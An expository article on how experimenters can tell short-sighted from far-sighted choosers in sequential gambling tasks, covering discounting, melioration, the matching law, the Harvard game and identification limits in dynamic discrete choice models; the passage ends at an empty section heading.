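# Telling Short-Sighted from Far-Sighted Choice in Sequential Gambling Tasks

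## The two strategies and what a test must show

In a sequential gambling task, a person, an animal or a computer program repeatedly chooses between options whose payouts usually depend partly on chance. In many such tasks, a choice brings a reward now and also changes what later choices will pay. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists use these tasks to find out whether a chooser looks ahead. The next-step strategy, also called myopic or short-sighted, is to choose the option with the highest expected reward on the present trial, regardless of its effect on later trials. The long-run or far-sighted strategy is to choose so as to earn the most over many trials. However, an experimenter sees only choices and rewards, and two people with different aims can make the same choices.

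Suppose Ana and Ben each sit at a machine with two buttons, A and B, and no announced last press. What a button pays depends on the press before. Right after an A, another A pays nothing, while B pays a dollar one time in five. Right after a B, A pays a dollar for certain and B pays it four times in ten. Both players know all this. Ana asks only which button has the better chance of paying now. After an A that is B, after a B it is A, so she alternates. Ben wants the highest earnings per press over the long run. Pressing A throughout earns nothing, pressing B throughout earns 40 cents a press, and alternating earns 60 cents, which no other rule beats. So Ben alternates too, and from the same starting point their presses match one for one, for as long as anyone cares to watch. (The payoffs come from a worked example by Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching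 Law?*)

### The terms

The payoff schedule is the rule that determines the reward for each choice, which in some tasks also depends on past choices. The state is whatever about the past affects present payoffs. On Ana's machine, the state is just the last press. A description of the state is good enough if, once you know it and the present choice, no further detail of the history would help you predict the reward or the next state. When the length of a session is announced, the state also includes the number of presses left, at least for a player who plans.

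A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each choice in each state. Ana and Ben have the same policy but different objectives, and a test of foresight is meant to identify the objective.

The expected next-step reward of an option is its average payoff in the present state. The long-run return adds up the rewards that follow, and usually gives less weight to later ones. With r₁ for the reward of the present trial, r₂ for that of the next and so on, the discounted return is

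G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a dollar two presses away counts for 81 cents. At γ = 0 every term after the first vanishes, so that maximising the expected value of G means maximising the expected value of r₁, which is the next-step strategy. As γ approaches 1 the far future counts for nearly as much as the present. At exactly 1 the sum can grow without limit in a task that never ends, and writers then use the average reward per trial instead.

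The table gives the expected discounted return, in dollars, of each possible press on the machine, for a player who alternates from then on.

| Discount factor | After A, press A | After A, press B | After B, press A | After B, press B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 5.21 | 5.79 | 6.21 | 5.99 |
| 0.99 | 59.20 | 59.80 | 60.20 | 60.00 |

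In every row, the better press is the one that alternates. This is true for every discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so perfect alternation is compatible with any discount factor in that range.

### Identification and statistical power

Econometricians would say that choices on this machine do not identify the discount factor. A quantity is identifiable if enough observed choices, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, asks roughly whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, formally define two sets of parameter values as observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to (almost) every possible outcome. On this machine, Ana's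 discount factor of 0 and Ben's of, say, 0.99 are observationally equivalent.

More presses will not help, but changing the task can. The experimenter could wait until a player has just pressed B and then announce that two presses remain. Ana presses A for a sure dollar and then B for an expected 20 cents, for a total of $1.20. Ben does better to press B first, for an expected 40 cents, because that leaves the sure dollar for the last press, for a total of $1.40. A player with discount factor γ values Ana's sequence at 1 + 0.2γ and Ben's at 0.4 + γ, so Ben's is better when γ exceeds 0.75. One noiseless choice therefore shows whether the player's discount factor is above or below 0.75, but not its exact value. Dufour and Hsiao's definition covers this case, because it counts a feature of a parameter as identifiable if all observationally equivalent values share it, even when the parameter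 itself is not identifiable.

Lack of statistical power is a different problem, in which the strategies predict different data but the experimenter has too little of it. This is easier to fix, because more trials are enough. Suppose that on some other task short-sighted players press A on 55 per cent of trials and far-sighted players on 45 per cent, with each press independent of the others. In a record of 20 presses, the standard error of the observed share of A presses is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap between the strategies. In a record of 2,000 presses it is about one point, so the two kinds of player are easy to tell apart.

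Lewbel notes that the study of identification logically comes before estimation and testing. This is easy to forget once a model has been fitted, because a discount factor can have a narrow error bar even when an assumption, rather than the data, determined its value. Identification always rests on assumptions. The threshold of 0.75 relies on players knowing the payoffs, making no mistakes and valuing two dollars twice as much as one. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from the established result that choices alone do not determine the discount factor when the value of the rewards is unknown.

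### Four causes of short-sighted-looking choice

Even a task on which the two strategies part leaves open why someone follows the short-sighted one. For a chooser who plans, the value of an option is

expected next-step reward + γ × expected value of the state that follows.

A short-sighted record looks as if the second term were missing, and it can be missing for more than one reason. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, give the example of a diner who gets free hamburger and caviar. Hamburger tastes the same however much of it the diner has eaten lately, but caviar becomes less enjoyable the more of it the diner has eaten. A far-sighted diner rations the caviar so that it stays special, while a short-sighted one eats it until it is no better than hamburger.

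One diner may overeat caviar because she cares little about later meals. She has considered that eating it now will make her enjoy it less later, but her discount factor is close to 0. A second diner cares about later meals and would agree, if asked, that he will tire of caviar, but he never thinks beyond the present meal. His planning depth, the number of later trials he takes into account, is zero. A third would gladly plan but doesn't know that tonight's caviar affects tomorrow's. In the formula above, the second term is then the same for both dishes and drops out of the comparison. A fourth works out the right ration but often chooses the wrong dish, through inattention or because he is still trying things out.

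If the first diner's discount factor is exactly 0, the first three diners make identical choices in every state, since each takes the dish with the highest expected next-step reward. No record from this task, however long, can distinguish them, but evidence from outside the record might. For example, telling the diners that caviar becomes less enjoyable the more they eat it should change what the ignorant diner eats but not what the indifferent one eats.

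Noise affects choices somewhat differently. If the far-sighted choice is always the same one of two options, random slips that favour neither option can raise the share of tempting choices to at most one half. A share reliably above that needs another explanation, such as a habit of pressing the left-hand button. But this argument assumes that the slips favour neither option, and conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions about noise. In the class of models that Abbring and Daljord study, if the distribution of the random element is left almost unrestricted, the choices do not rule out any discount factor.

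Herrnstein and colleagues name three of the four causes, leaving out noise: unawareness of the later effect, ignorance of how to respond to it, and a "motivational downgrading" of delayed consequences. They call the first two cognitive. They also propose an index, μ, for the weight a chooser gives to the effect of present choices on later enjoyment, with μ = 0 for someone who ignores it and μ = 1 for someone who takes it fully into account. The index is useful as a description, but a low value is equally consistent with indifference, failure to plan and ignorance. They leave open whether a full theory of μ would need to distinguish these causes.

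The case of ignorance probably deserves the most suspicion in experiments, because participants usually have to discover the payoff schedule by playing. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the possible outcomes and the relevant factors are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The experimenter wrote the schedule and so sees a choice under risk, while the participant faces uncertainty. A choice that is a mistake given the schedule may therefore be sensible given what the participant has seen of it.

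Econometric models often rule out this possibility by assumption. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for instance, assumes that choosers have rational expectations, so the observed transitions between states also reveal what they expect. This is a reasonable way to isolate time preference if people know how states change. If they don't, the estimates of the model's other parameters absorb the effects of their ignorance, and a player who hasn't noticed the later effect can appear impatient.

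Writers use "myopia" for all four. Herrnstein (1990), in *Rational Choice Theory*, calls impulsive decisions "temporally myopic", meaning that nearby rewards influence them too strongly. Abbring and Daljord use "myopic preferences" to mean a discount factor of 0. A score that measures myopia by counting tempting choices also counts those that result from slips or ignorance. In machine learning, the word can describe how an agent is trained rather than how it behaves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call optimisation myopic when it accounts for only the reward of the next action, which they equate with γ = 0 or a horizon of one step. They caution that an agent trained this way may still act in ways that work over longer periods.

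### Melioration

Melioration is another strategy called myopia, and it differs from Ana's. A meliorating chooser shifts towards the option with the higher recent average payoff and ignores the effect on later payoffs. The psychologists Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan introduced the idea, writing that "behaviour shifts toward higher local rates of reinforcement" (quoted in Zschache, 2016, *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*). The local rate is the reward obtained from an option divided by the time spent on it. Zschache turns this into a short algorithm that tracks the average of all the rewards from each option and picks the option with the higher average, apart from occasional random trials. Others average over a shorter stretch. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) points out that melioration theory does not specify the stretch, so anyone who tests it has to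 choose one.

Under melioration, choices stop shifting when the options in use have equal average rewards. This condition is the matching law, under which each option's share of choices equals its share of the rewards obtained. Melioration is a proposed mechanism that should produce this matching pattern.

The next-step strategy requires the expected payoff of each option in the present state. Melioration requires only a memory of what each option has paid, which can mix payoffs from different states. Carl, a meliorating player on the two-button machine, does not keep track of his last press, so each press is independent of the one before. If he presses A with probability p, then A pays him 1 − p on average and B pays 0.4 − 0.2p. He shifts towards A when p is below 0.75, because A's average is then higher, and towards B when p is above 0.75. He therefore settles at 0.75, where both buttons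 average 25 cents. Sakai and Fukai derive this figure and show that such a player could average at most 45 cents, by pressing A a quarter of the time. Ana, who looks only one press ahead but knows which button she pressed last, averages 60 cents.

Writers often treat the two strategies as one, partly because the definition of melioration is ambiguous. Herrnstein and colleagues describe it as choosing the alternative with the "currently higher yield", and "currently" can mean on this trial or on average over recent trials. The two strategies also usually make the same choice in the Harvard game, the field's favourite task. In that game, one option always pays more now, but choosing it lowers the later payoffs of both. The next-step strategy takes that option every time, and recent averages usually favour it too. Payoffs commonly depend on the last ten choices, so a single choice changes the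 state only a little, and an option's recent payoffs are a fair guide to its next one. On Ana's machine, the state can flip with every press, so the recent average is a poor guide.

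## Payoff schedules on which the two strategies agree or part

An experimenter can calculate from the payoff schedule, before anyone plays, whether a task could distinguish Ana from Ben. The simplest calculation assumes that the players know the schedule and value its payoffs at their programmed amounts, so that two cents are worth exactly twice as much as one.

### When choices leave later payoffs alone

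The two strategies agree most plainly on the two-armed bandit, where each option pays with a fixed probability, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, whatever the player has pressed before. Ana presses A every time. Ben does too, because he will face the same machine on the next trial whichever button he presses, so he only has to compare the immediate payoffs. They will still agree if the probabilities drift from hour to hour, as long as their own presses don't influence the drift.

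Herrnstein and colleagues use an index, μ, for the weight that a chooser gives to later effects. Where there are no later effects, μ is multiplied by zero, so any value of μ fits the same choices. They add that experimental economics seems to have succeeded mostly in situations of this kind, or in ones where people respond properly to the later effects. If they are right, many experiments in which people maximised their earnings are no evidence of foresight.

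The matching law is an even weaker test on a bandit. Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009), in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, point out that two policies satisfy it, namely always pressing A and always pressing B. The law compares the average rewards of only the options in use, so a player who always presses the same button satisfies it, even if that button is the worse one.

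The assumption that players know the schedule matters even in a bandit. Suppose two presses remain. B pays 50 cents for certain, while A pays either a dollar every time or nothing ever, and the player thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it pays the dollar. Ana, who considers only the next press, compares an expected 40 cents with 50 and presses B. Ben, who considers both presses, starts with A, because he can press it again if it pays and switch to B if it doesn't. He expects 40 cents from the first press and 70 from the second, or $1.10 in total, against $1.00 from pressing B twice. Neither button changes what the machine will pay, but pressing A gives him information he can use on the next press. The two strategies therefore agree on a bandit only once the players have nothing useful left to learn about it.

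### The condition for agreement

In most tasks that set the two strategies against each other, the payoffs depend on x, the share of the player's recent choices that went to A. Let rA(x) and rB(x) be the average payoffs of the two options at that allocation. A player who holds the allocation at x earns, per trial,

R(x) = x·rA(x) + (1 − x)·rB(x).

If the player shifts the allocation slightly towards A, average earnings change at the rate

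R′(x) = [rA(x) − rB(x)] + x·rA′(x) + (1 − x)·rB′(x),

where a prime marks a rate of change with respect to x. The bracket is the difference between what the two options pay now. The other two terms are the later effect. They measure how each option's payoff responds to the shift, weighted by how often the player collects that payoff.

Ana looks only at the bracket. When A pays more she presses A, which raises x. On many schedules this shrinks A's advantage until the two options pay the same, so she settles at the crossing point, where the bracket is zero. If the payoffs depend on a long stretch of past choices, Carl, the meliorating player, ends up in about the same place. The best fixed allocation, by contrast, makes the whole sum zero, unless it lies at one end of the range. The two allocations therefore coincide only if, at the crossing point,

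x·rA′(x) + (1 − x)·rB′(x) = 0.

The schedule rA = 1 − x and rB = x meets this condition. Each option pays less the more the player uses it, and both pay 0.5 at x = 1/2. The last two terms of R′ are −1/2 and +1/2 there, so they cancel, and R(x) = 2x(1 − x) peaks at the same point. Ana and a player who wants the best fixed allocation both divide their presses evenly, so an experimenter who records only the shares cannot tell how far ahead either of them looks.

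The two strategies can also agree when the payoff lines cross away from x = 1/2. With rA = 0.7 − 0.6x and rB = 0.4 + 0.3x, the lines cross at x = 1/3. A's payoff falls twice as fast as B's rises, but the player presses A half as often as B, so the effects on later payoffs cancel and R is again at its maximum. Li, McClure and colleagues (2006) used a schedule with this property, called "matching shoulders", in a brain-imaging study, *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*. The payoffs depended on the last 20 choices, and the lines crossed at the best allocation, about one third A. People tend to stay near this point, which is where both strategies lead.

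Cancellation alone does not guarantee that the strategies agree at the crossing point. Swapping the payoffs of the first example gives rA = x and rB = 1 − x, so each option pays more the more the player uses it. The options still pay the same at one half and the later effects still cancel, but R is now at its minimum there. Ana won't stay at that point. As soon as one option pays more, she presses it, which widens the gap, until she presses nothing else and earns the highest payoff on the schedule every time. Ben would go to the same end of the range, so the strategies agree there instead of at the crossing point.

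### Schedules that separate the two

Loewenstein and colleagues plot a schedule on which the condition fails badly. They present it as a model of addiction, in which A stands for taking a drug and B for doing something else. The payoffs are rA = 0.9 − 0.7x and rB = 0.5 − 0.2x, where x is the share of recent choices that went to the drug. Frequent use reduces the pleasure of the drug and, to a lesser extent, of everything else.

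The lines cross at x = 0.8, where both options pay 0.34, but average earnings, R(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x − 0.5x², peak at 0.52 when x = 0.2. A next-step player who starts at this best allocation will leave it at once, because the drug pays 0.76 there and the alternative only 0.46. The drug remains the better next step until x = 0.8, though its advantage shrinks along the way. By then, average earnings have fallen by about a third. The two terms that the player ignored add up to −0.6 at the crossing point, so shifting back towards the alternative would raise earnings substantially, but only later.

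A player who at first misses the best allocation on this schedule could still find it by small experiments, because earnings improve steadily on the way from 0.8 back to 0.2. Small experiments are less likely to work on the "rising optimum" schedule that Li and colleagues used. Its crossing point is also at about one third A, but the best policy is to press A every time. A player who moves from the crossing point towards that policy earns less at first and more only after persisting. A long-run player who knows the schedule will accept the temporary loss, but one who only tries small shifts and keeps those that help may stay at the crossing point indefinitely. Finding a player there is therefore weaker evidence of short-sightedness than it seems.

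Li and colleagues also used a "flat returns" schedule, on which every allocation earns the same average. A next-step player still moves towards the crossing point, at about 40 per cent A, while a player who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer or avoid it. So a player who stays well away from the crossing point is probably not following the next-step strategy, but one who stays near it may be following either.

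Schedules with a large gap between the strategies may be unusual. *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024) calculates that matching earns on average around 90 per cent of the maximum possible gain across a wide range of situations with diminishing returns. In Herrnstein and colleagues' typical experiment, by contrast, consistently maximising would earn about 50 per cent more than consistently meliorating. The large gap is good design, since a test needs strategies that lead to different behaviour. But a rule that does badly in these experiments may earn nearly as much as maximising elsewhere, so total earnings on an ordinary schedule are a poor guide to which rule someone follows.

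When the payoff lines cross, the difference between the current payoffs shrinks as the player approaches the crossing point, so a next-step player has less and less reason to keep moving towards it. On the addiction schedule, the drug's advantage falls from 0.15 at x = 0.5 to 0.05 at x = 0.7. A player who finds such small differences hard to detect may stop somewhere in the middle of the range. Herrnstein and colleagues conclude that parallel lines, on which the difference is the same at every allocation, test melioration against maximisation better than crossing lines do. They also caution that an even split is ambiguous, since it can come from indifference between the options or from some other process that happens to end there.

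### Sakai and Fukai's general result

The derivation above used two options and payoffs that depend on a recent share. Sakai and Fukai prove a more general version. Let pₐ be the probability with which a player chooses option a, and let rₐ be the average reward on the trials when the player chooses it. Average earnings are the sum of pₐrₐ over all the options. A small adjustment to the player's policy changes this sum in two ways:

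change in earnings = Σ rₐ·dpₐ + Σ pₐ·drₐ.

The first sum is the effect of choosing some options more often and others less often at the current payoffs. The second is the effect of this change in frequencies on the payoffs. At a maximum, the two sums must add to zero for every small adjustment that keeps all the options in use.

Now suppose the player tries to maximise earnings but overlooks how past choices affect payoffs. This player omits the second sum and stops adjusting once Σ rₐ·dpₐ is zero. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the player can raise one only by lowering others by the same total. If one option in use paid more than another, moving a little probability from the worse to the better would make the sum positive. So the player can stop only when all the options in use have the same average reward, which is the matching law.

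The proof does not depend on a particular learning algorithm or payoff schedule. It requires that the player can adjust the choice probabilities smoothly in every direction, and in this form it covers players whose choices do not depend on their previous ones. The main lesson for a test of foresight is that a player who matches may still be trying to earn the most over the long run. The player in the proof has the same goal as Ben but an incomplete idea of how the payoffs arise.

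The two-button machine shows how much this omission can reduce earnings. A player who ignores the last press earns R(x) = 0.4 + 0.4x − 0.8x², so Carl earns only 0.25 at x = 0.75, compared with the 0.45 available at x = 0.25. The later effects at Carl's allocation add up to −0.8, so the condition for agreement is far from met.

Yet Ana and Ben both alternate on this machine, and each earns 0.6. This is consistent with R(x), which describes only players who ignore the order of past presses. On this machine, Ana gains more from knowing the last press than a player without that knowledge would gain from considering the future. An experimenter who used the machine to detect foresight would probably detect memory instead.

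Loewenstein and colleagues separate knowledge of past choices from concern for later rewards by treating one player as a series of selves, each of whom makes a single choice. An equilibrium is a pattern that no self could improve on by changing only its own choice. If no self knows the earlier choices or cares about later rewards, there is an equilibrium in which every self uses the same probabilities and the choices obey the matching law. All the selves would earn more at the best fixed mixture, but any one of them could then gain by choosing differently, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the selves value later rewards fully but still do not know the past, the best fixed mixture becomes an equilibrium. If they also know the past, each choice generally depends on the earlier ones, and the resulting sequence is generally periodic. Loewenstein and colleagues do not offer the selves as a description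 of how people think. They write that people remember what they have just done and care about what comes next, but may be unable to work out how the two are connected.

### Agreement on shares but not on order

A periodic sequence can earn more than any fixed mixture, even on a schedule where the two strategies seemed to agree. If rA = 1 − x and rB = x again, and x is A's share of the previous 20 choices, each choice pays the fraction of those 20 that differ from it. A player who strictly alternates always has ten presses of each button among the previous 20 and earns 0.5 every time. A player who tosses a fair coin before each press also averages 0.5, the most any fixed mixture can earn.

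Suppose a player alternates between 13 presses of A and 13 of B. At the start of a run of A, the window holds 13 presses of B and 7 of A, so A pays 0.65. It pays 0.65 for the first eight presses, because the first seven only replace old presses of A as they leave the window. Over the next five presses the payoff falls in steps of 0.05 to 0.40, and the player then switches to B. The 13 payoffs total 7.7, an average of about 0.59. Runs of 14 or 15 average slightly more, at 0.60.

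On the last two presses of each run, the player takes 0.45 and 0.40 when the other button would have paid 0.55 and 0.60, which Ana would never do. Her choices depend partly on how she breaks ties. If she alternates, both buttons pay the same on every press, so alternation is consistent with the next-step strategy. If she stays with her current button on ties, and her last 20 presses were all on one button, she falls into runs of 11 and earns about 0.55. The planner gains by staying two or three presses longer than she does, which lets the other button recover.

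So the condition for agreement guarantees only that the next-step player and the best fixed mixture choose the options in the same overall proportions. All the players in this example press each button half the time, and an experimenter who averaged over the session would class them together. The order of the presses could distinguish them if a player knows the schedule and can use it. This is hard because a window of 20 choices between two options has about a million possible histories, and Loewenstein and colleagues note that the 40-choice window of one experiment with human subjects has about a trillion. A player who shows no clever pattern may therefore just have found it too hard to work out.

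### The Harvard game

In the Harvard game, order offers no such advantage. In the version that Sims and colleagues used, every reward is two cents, and the chance of receiving it depends on n, the number of far-sighted choices among the last ten. The chances are

far-sighted option: (2/3)(n/10)

tempting option: 1/3 + (2/3)(n/10).

With x = n/10 for the share of far-sighted choices, average rewards per trial are

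R(x) = x·(2/3)x + (1 − x)·(1/3 + (2/3)x) = (1 + x)/3.

Earnings therefore rise in a straight line from one reward every three trials, for a player who always takes the tempting option, to two every three trials, for a player who never takes it. Over the experiment's 800 trials, the first player can expect to earn $5.33 and the second $10.67. The two payoff lines are parallel, and the tempting option's chance of paying is always higher by one third, so Ana takes it on every trial.

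A single far-sighted choice earns a third of a reward less now than a tempting choice made at the same moment. But it stays in the ten-choice window for the next ten trials and raises the chance of a reward on each of them by 1/15, whichever option the player then chooses. Over ten trials, this adds up to two thirds of a reward, twice the immediate loss.

Because the later benefit does not depend on the player's other choices, each choice can be judged separately, and the comparison comes out the same in every state. Runs and alternations gain nothing, and a long-run player doesn't need to remember anything. For a player with discount factor γ, the far-sighted option is better when

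(1/15)(γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁰) > 1/3,

that is, when the ten discounted terms add up to more than 5. At γ = 0.86 they add up to 4.78, and at γ = 0.87 to 5.03, so the threshold is just under 0.87. A player who gives full weight to a limited number of later trials and none to the rest should choose the far-sighted option if that number is more than five. Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, obtained a similar figure by simulating a learner on this schedule, which had to consider sequences of six or more choices before it learned to maximise.

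When players foresee no end to the game, their choices depend only on whether their discount factor is above or below the threshold. Discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.85 all produce an unbroken series of tempting choices, while 0.9 and 0.999 both produce an unbroken series of far-sighted ones. One Harvard game can therefore show only which side of the threshold a player is on, and a player who always takes the tempting option may still give later rewards some weight. A player who keeps mixing the two options fits neither strategy, except in the unlikely case of a discount factor exactly at the threshold. Mixing suggests noise, exploration or ignorance of the schedule.

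The threshold also helps in judging why players make tempting choices. Sims and colleagues' sessions of 800 trials lasted about 45 minutes, or about three and a half seconds per trial. At the threshold, a reward loses half its value in about five trials, or 17 seconds. Probably few people discount money so steeply, and in this experiment they received all of it at the end, so a player who cared only about the money had almost no reason to discount later trials more than earlier ones. A player could still be impatient to see the next reward on the screen. But for players who keep taking the tempting option, failure to plan or ignorance of the schedule seems a better first guess than indifference to later money.

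### How the horizon changes the answer

Sims and colleagues mention that the best strategy switches to the tempting option for the last few trials. With m trials still to come, a far-sighted choice brings at most m/15 of a reward later, so for a player who does not discount, it is worthwhile only if m is more than 5. Such a player should take the tempting option on the last five trials and is indifferent on the sixth from last. Ana has no reason to change her choices at the end, so a switch at the right moment, by a player who knows how many trials remain, is evidence of planning.

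The timing of the switch can help narrow down the discount factor. A player with γ = 0.95 should stay far-sighted while at least six trials remain, and a player with γ = 0.9 while at least eight remain. But each session has only one ending, and the relevant stretch is less than ten trials long, so a few mistaken choices would hide the pattern.

Players can misjudge the two strategies if they compare them over too few trials. A player who has long taken the tempting option earns, on average, one reward every three trials. If she switches to the far-sighted option, her first choice has no chance of a reward, her second has a chance of 1/15, her third 2/15, and her chance returns to one third only on the sixth. After ten trials, she is still a third of a reward behind where she would have been without switching. She draws level after 11 and is ahead from the twelfth on. In an early experiment,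 Neth and colleagues gave participants feedback on their earnings every ten trials to encourage a longer view, but later realised that constant tempting choice still earns more over ten trials. In the next experiment, they used projections over at least 20 trials.

### A series of games

Neth and colleagues write the schedule in a general form that shows how to move the threshold. The tempting option pays C more than the far-sighted one at every allocation, and both payoffs fall by a total of A as the share of tempting choices in the last w trials goes from none to all. (They define the slope as a negative number, and A here is its size.) Each tempting choice gains C now and costs A/w on each of the next w trials. Without discounting, the far-sighted option is better if A exceeds C. With discounting, it is better if

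γ + γ² + … + γʷ > wC/A.

An experimenter can therefore change the threshold by changing C, A or w. This is easiest to see when the payoffs are guaranteed amounts of money. Suppose each far-sighted choice adds one cent to every payoff over the next ten trials, and the tempting option pays c cents more now. When c = 5, this is the Harvard game with its payoffs scaled up. The table gives the thresholds for five such games.

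| Immediate advantage of the tempting option | Far-sighted option is better if the discount factor exceeds | Or if the number of later trials that count in full exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 cents | 0.76 | 3 |
| 5 cents | 0.87 | 5 |
| 7 cents | 0.93 | 7 |
| 9 cents | 0.98 | 9 |

A player who takes the far-sighted option in the games at 1, 3 and 5 cents and the tempting one at 7 and 9 has a discount factor between 0.87 and 0.93, assuming that factor is constant. Adding a game at 6 cents, where the threshold is about 0.90, would roughly halve this interval. At 10 cents the cost equals the undiscounted benefit, so every allocation earns the same average. Above 10 cents, even a player who does not discount should take the tempting option.

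A series of games can also test whether a player has a constant discount factor at all. A single game cannot, because any player who always makes the same choice in it fits some discount factor. In the series, a player who switches to the tempting option at one immediate advantage should not switch back at a larger one. Someone who resists 7 cents but gives in to 3 either has no constant discount factor or does not understand the games. Real players will switch gradually, because near the threshold the two options are worth almost the same and small errors can decide the choice.

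The last column of the table shows that a player who counts six later trials in full and ignores the rest makes the same choices in all five games as a player with a discount factor of 0.88. More games with different immediate advantages would eventually separate these two players, but would never rule out every combination of discounting and limited planning depth. Each game with a ten-trial window shows only how the total weight of the next ten trials compares with c.

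Lengthening the window does more to separate the two strategies. Suppose the extra cent lasts for 30 trials instead of ten. The later benefit of a far-sighted choice rises from 5.3 cents to 7.2 for the player with a discount factor of 0.88, but stays at 6 for the player who looks six trials ahead, because she does not count the additional trials. If the tempting option has an immediate advantage of 6.5 cents, the discounter now takes the far-sighted option and the six-trial planner takes the tempting one.

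If people make more tempting choices as the window grows while the total later effect is held fixed, as it is in the Harvard game, ignorance and impatience are both possible reasons. Herrnstein and colleagues used windows of 3, 6, 10 and 20, and reasoned that a longer window makes the later effect harder to notice because each choice changes the payoffs less, though for more trials. That is likely, but a longer window also postpones more of the benefit. With the game's values of C and A, the threshold discount factor is about 0.69 for a window of 3, 0.80 for 6, 0.87 for 10 and 0.93 for 20. A player with a discount factor of 0.85 who understood the schedule perfectly would therefore take the far-sighted option with a window of 6 and the tempting one with a window of 10.

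All these thresholds also depend on players valuing the payoffs as programmed. Suppose a player enjoys pressing the tempting button itself, and this enjoyment is worth two extra cents to her. The 5-cent game is then a 7-cent game for her, with a threshold of 0.93 instead of 0.87. If her discount factor is 0.9, she takes the tempting option, and an experimenter who does not know she likes the button will conclude that her discount factor is below 0.87.

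## What choices reveal when the value of the rewards is unknown

An experimenter who knows what each button pays can still misjudge a player's discount factor by overlooking the player's slight preference for one button. If the experimenter assumes nothing about what the presses are worth, no record of choices from a single task, however long, can show whether the player looks ahead at all.

### A next-step player can copy any planner

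Suppose that, in any task, Q(s,a) is the total value to a far-sighted player of taking option a in state s and choosing optimally from then on, including the discounted value of the state that follows. In each state, he takes the option with the highest Q. Now suppose a second player has a discount factor of 0, so she considers only the present trial, but her immediate enjoyment of option a in state s equals Q(s,a). She also takes the option with the highest Q. The two players make the same choice in every state, so their choices alone can't show which of them is far-sighted.

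Their mistakes need not differ either. Economists usually model noisy choice by adding a random amount, which the player sees but the experimenter does not, to the value of each option on each trial. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a planner's choices in such a model have the same form as one-off choices with Q as the reward. If the random amounts are of the same kind for both players, the two have the same probability of choosing each option in every state.

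A next-step player needs only a small liking for one button to choose like a planner. In the Harvard game, a far-sighted choice gives up a third of a reward now and adds two thirds over the next ten trials. If Ben doesn't discount and sees no end to the game, he therefore prefers that choice by a third of a reward in every state. Ana, who considers only the next reward, will play exactly as he does if pressing the far-sighted button is itself worth more than a third of a reward to her. If it is worth two thirds, her preference is as strong as his, and with the same noise she will also press the other button as often as he does. Each reward in the version that Sims and colleagues used was two cents, so Ana would need to value each press at just over two thirds of a cent.

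Rawat and Rust note that setting each option's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the player chooses it will fit any record of noisy choices. If a player presses one button 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the rewards are −0.22 and −1.61. In their model, the value of a state is the logarithm of a sum. If later states are worth zero, these rewards make the sum 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so every state is worth zero. The player then gains nothing by reaching one state rather than another, and the same rewards reproduce the choices at every discount factor from 0 up to 1. Rawat and Rust use the example to warn that a perfect fit does not show that the estimated rewards are the true ones.

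### The negative results in econometrics

Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models. The standard version makes the following assumptions:

- The experimenter sees everything that affects the player's rewards and the next state, except for the random extras.
- The extras are independent from trial to trial and follow a known distribution.
- The player knows how each choice changes the state.
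- The player discounts by a constant factor.

Even under these assumptions, the choices do not determine the discount factor. John Rust proved this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much the choices leave undetermined. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) summarises their result as showing that, without restrictions on preferences, choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs.

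Abbring and Daljord give a short proof that, if the immediate reward of one reference option is set to zero in every state, then for every discount factor exactly one set of rewards fits the choices perfectly. The odds with which a player chooses between two options in a state determine the difference between their Q values. Because the reference option's reward is zero, these odds and the discount factor also determine the value of every state. Subtracting the discounted value of the future from each Q value then gives the immediate reward. This calculation works for any discount factor.

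For example, Dora plays a machine with two buttons, Left and Right, and the state is her last press. She presses Left 80 per cent of the time after a Left and 60 per cent of the time after a Right. The natural logarithm of her odds of pressing Left is therefore ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 after a Left and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 after a Right. If the extras have their usual distribution, each logarithm equals Q for Left minus Q for Right in that state, in units set by the size of the extras.

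Now suppose Right is worth the same to her whatever she pressed before. She takes Right half as often after a Left as after a Right, and under the model this means that having just pressed Left is worth ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 more to her than having just pressed Right. A Left press always leads to the better state, so

log odds of Left = immediate advantage of Left + 0.69γ.

The table gives the immediate advantage of Left that fits her choices at four discount factors.

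| Discount factor | Immediate advantage of Left after a Left | Immediate advantage of Left after a Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.28 |

All four rows predict 80 and 60 per cent. In the first row, Dora presses Left only because she likes it. In the last two, she would rather press Right after a Right, but usually presses Left for the sake of later trials. More data would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct.

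### Exclusion restrictions

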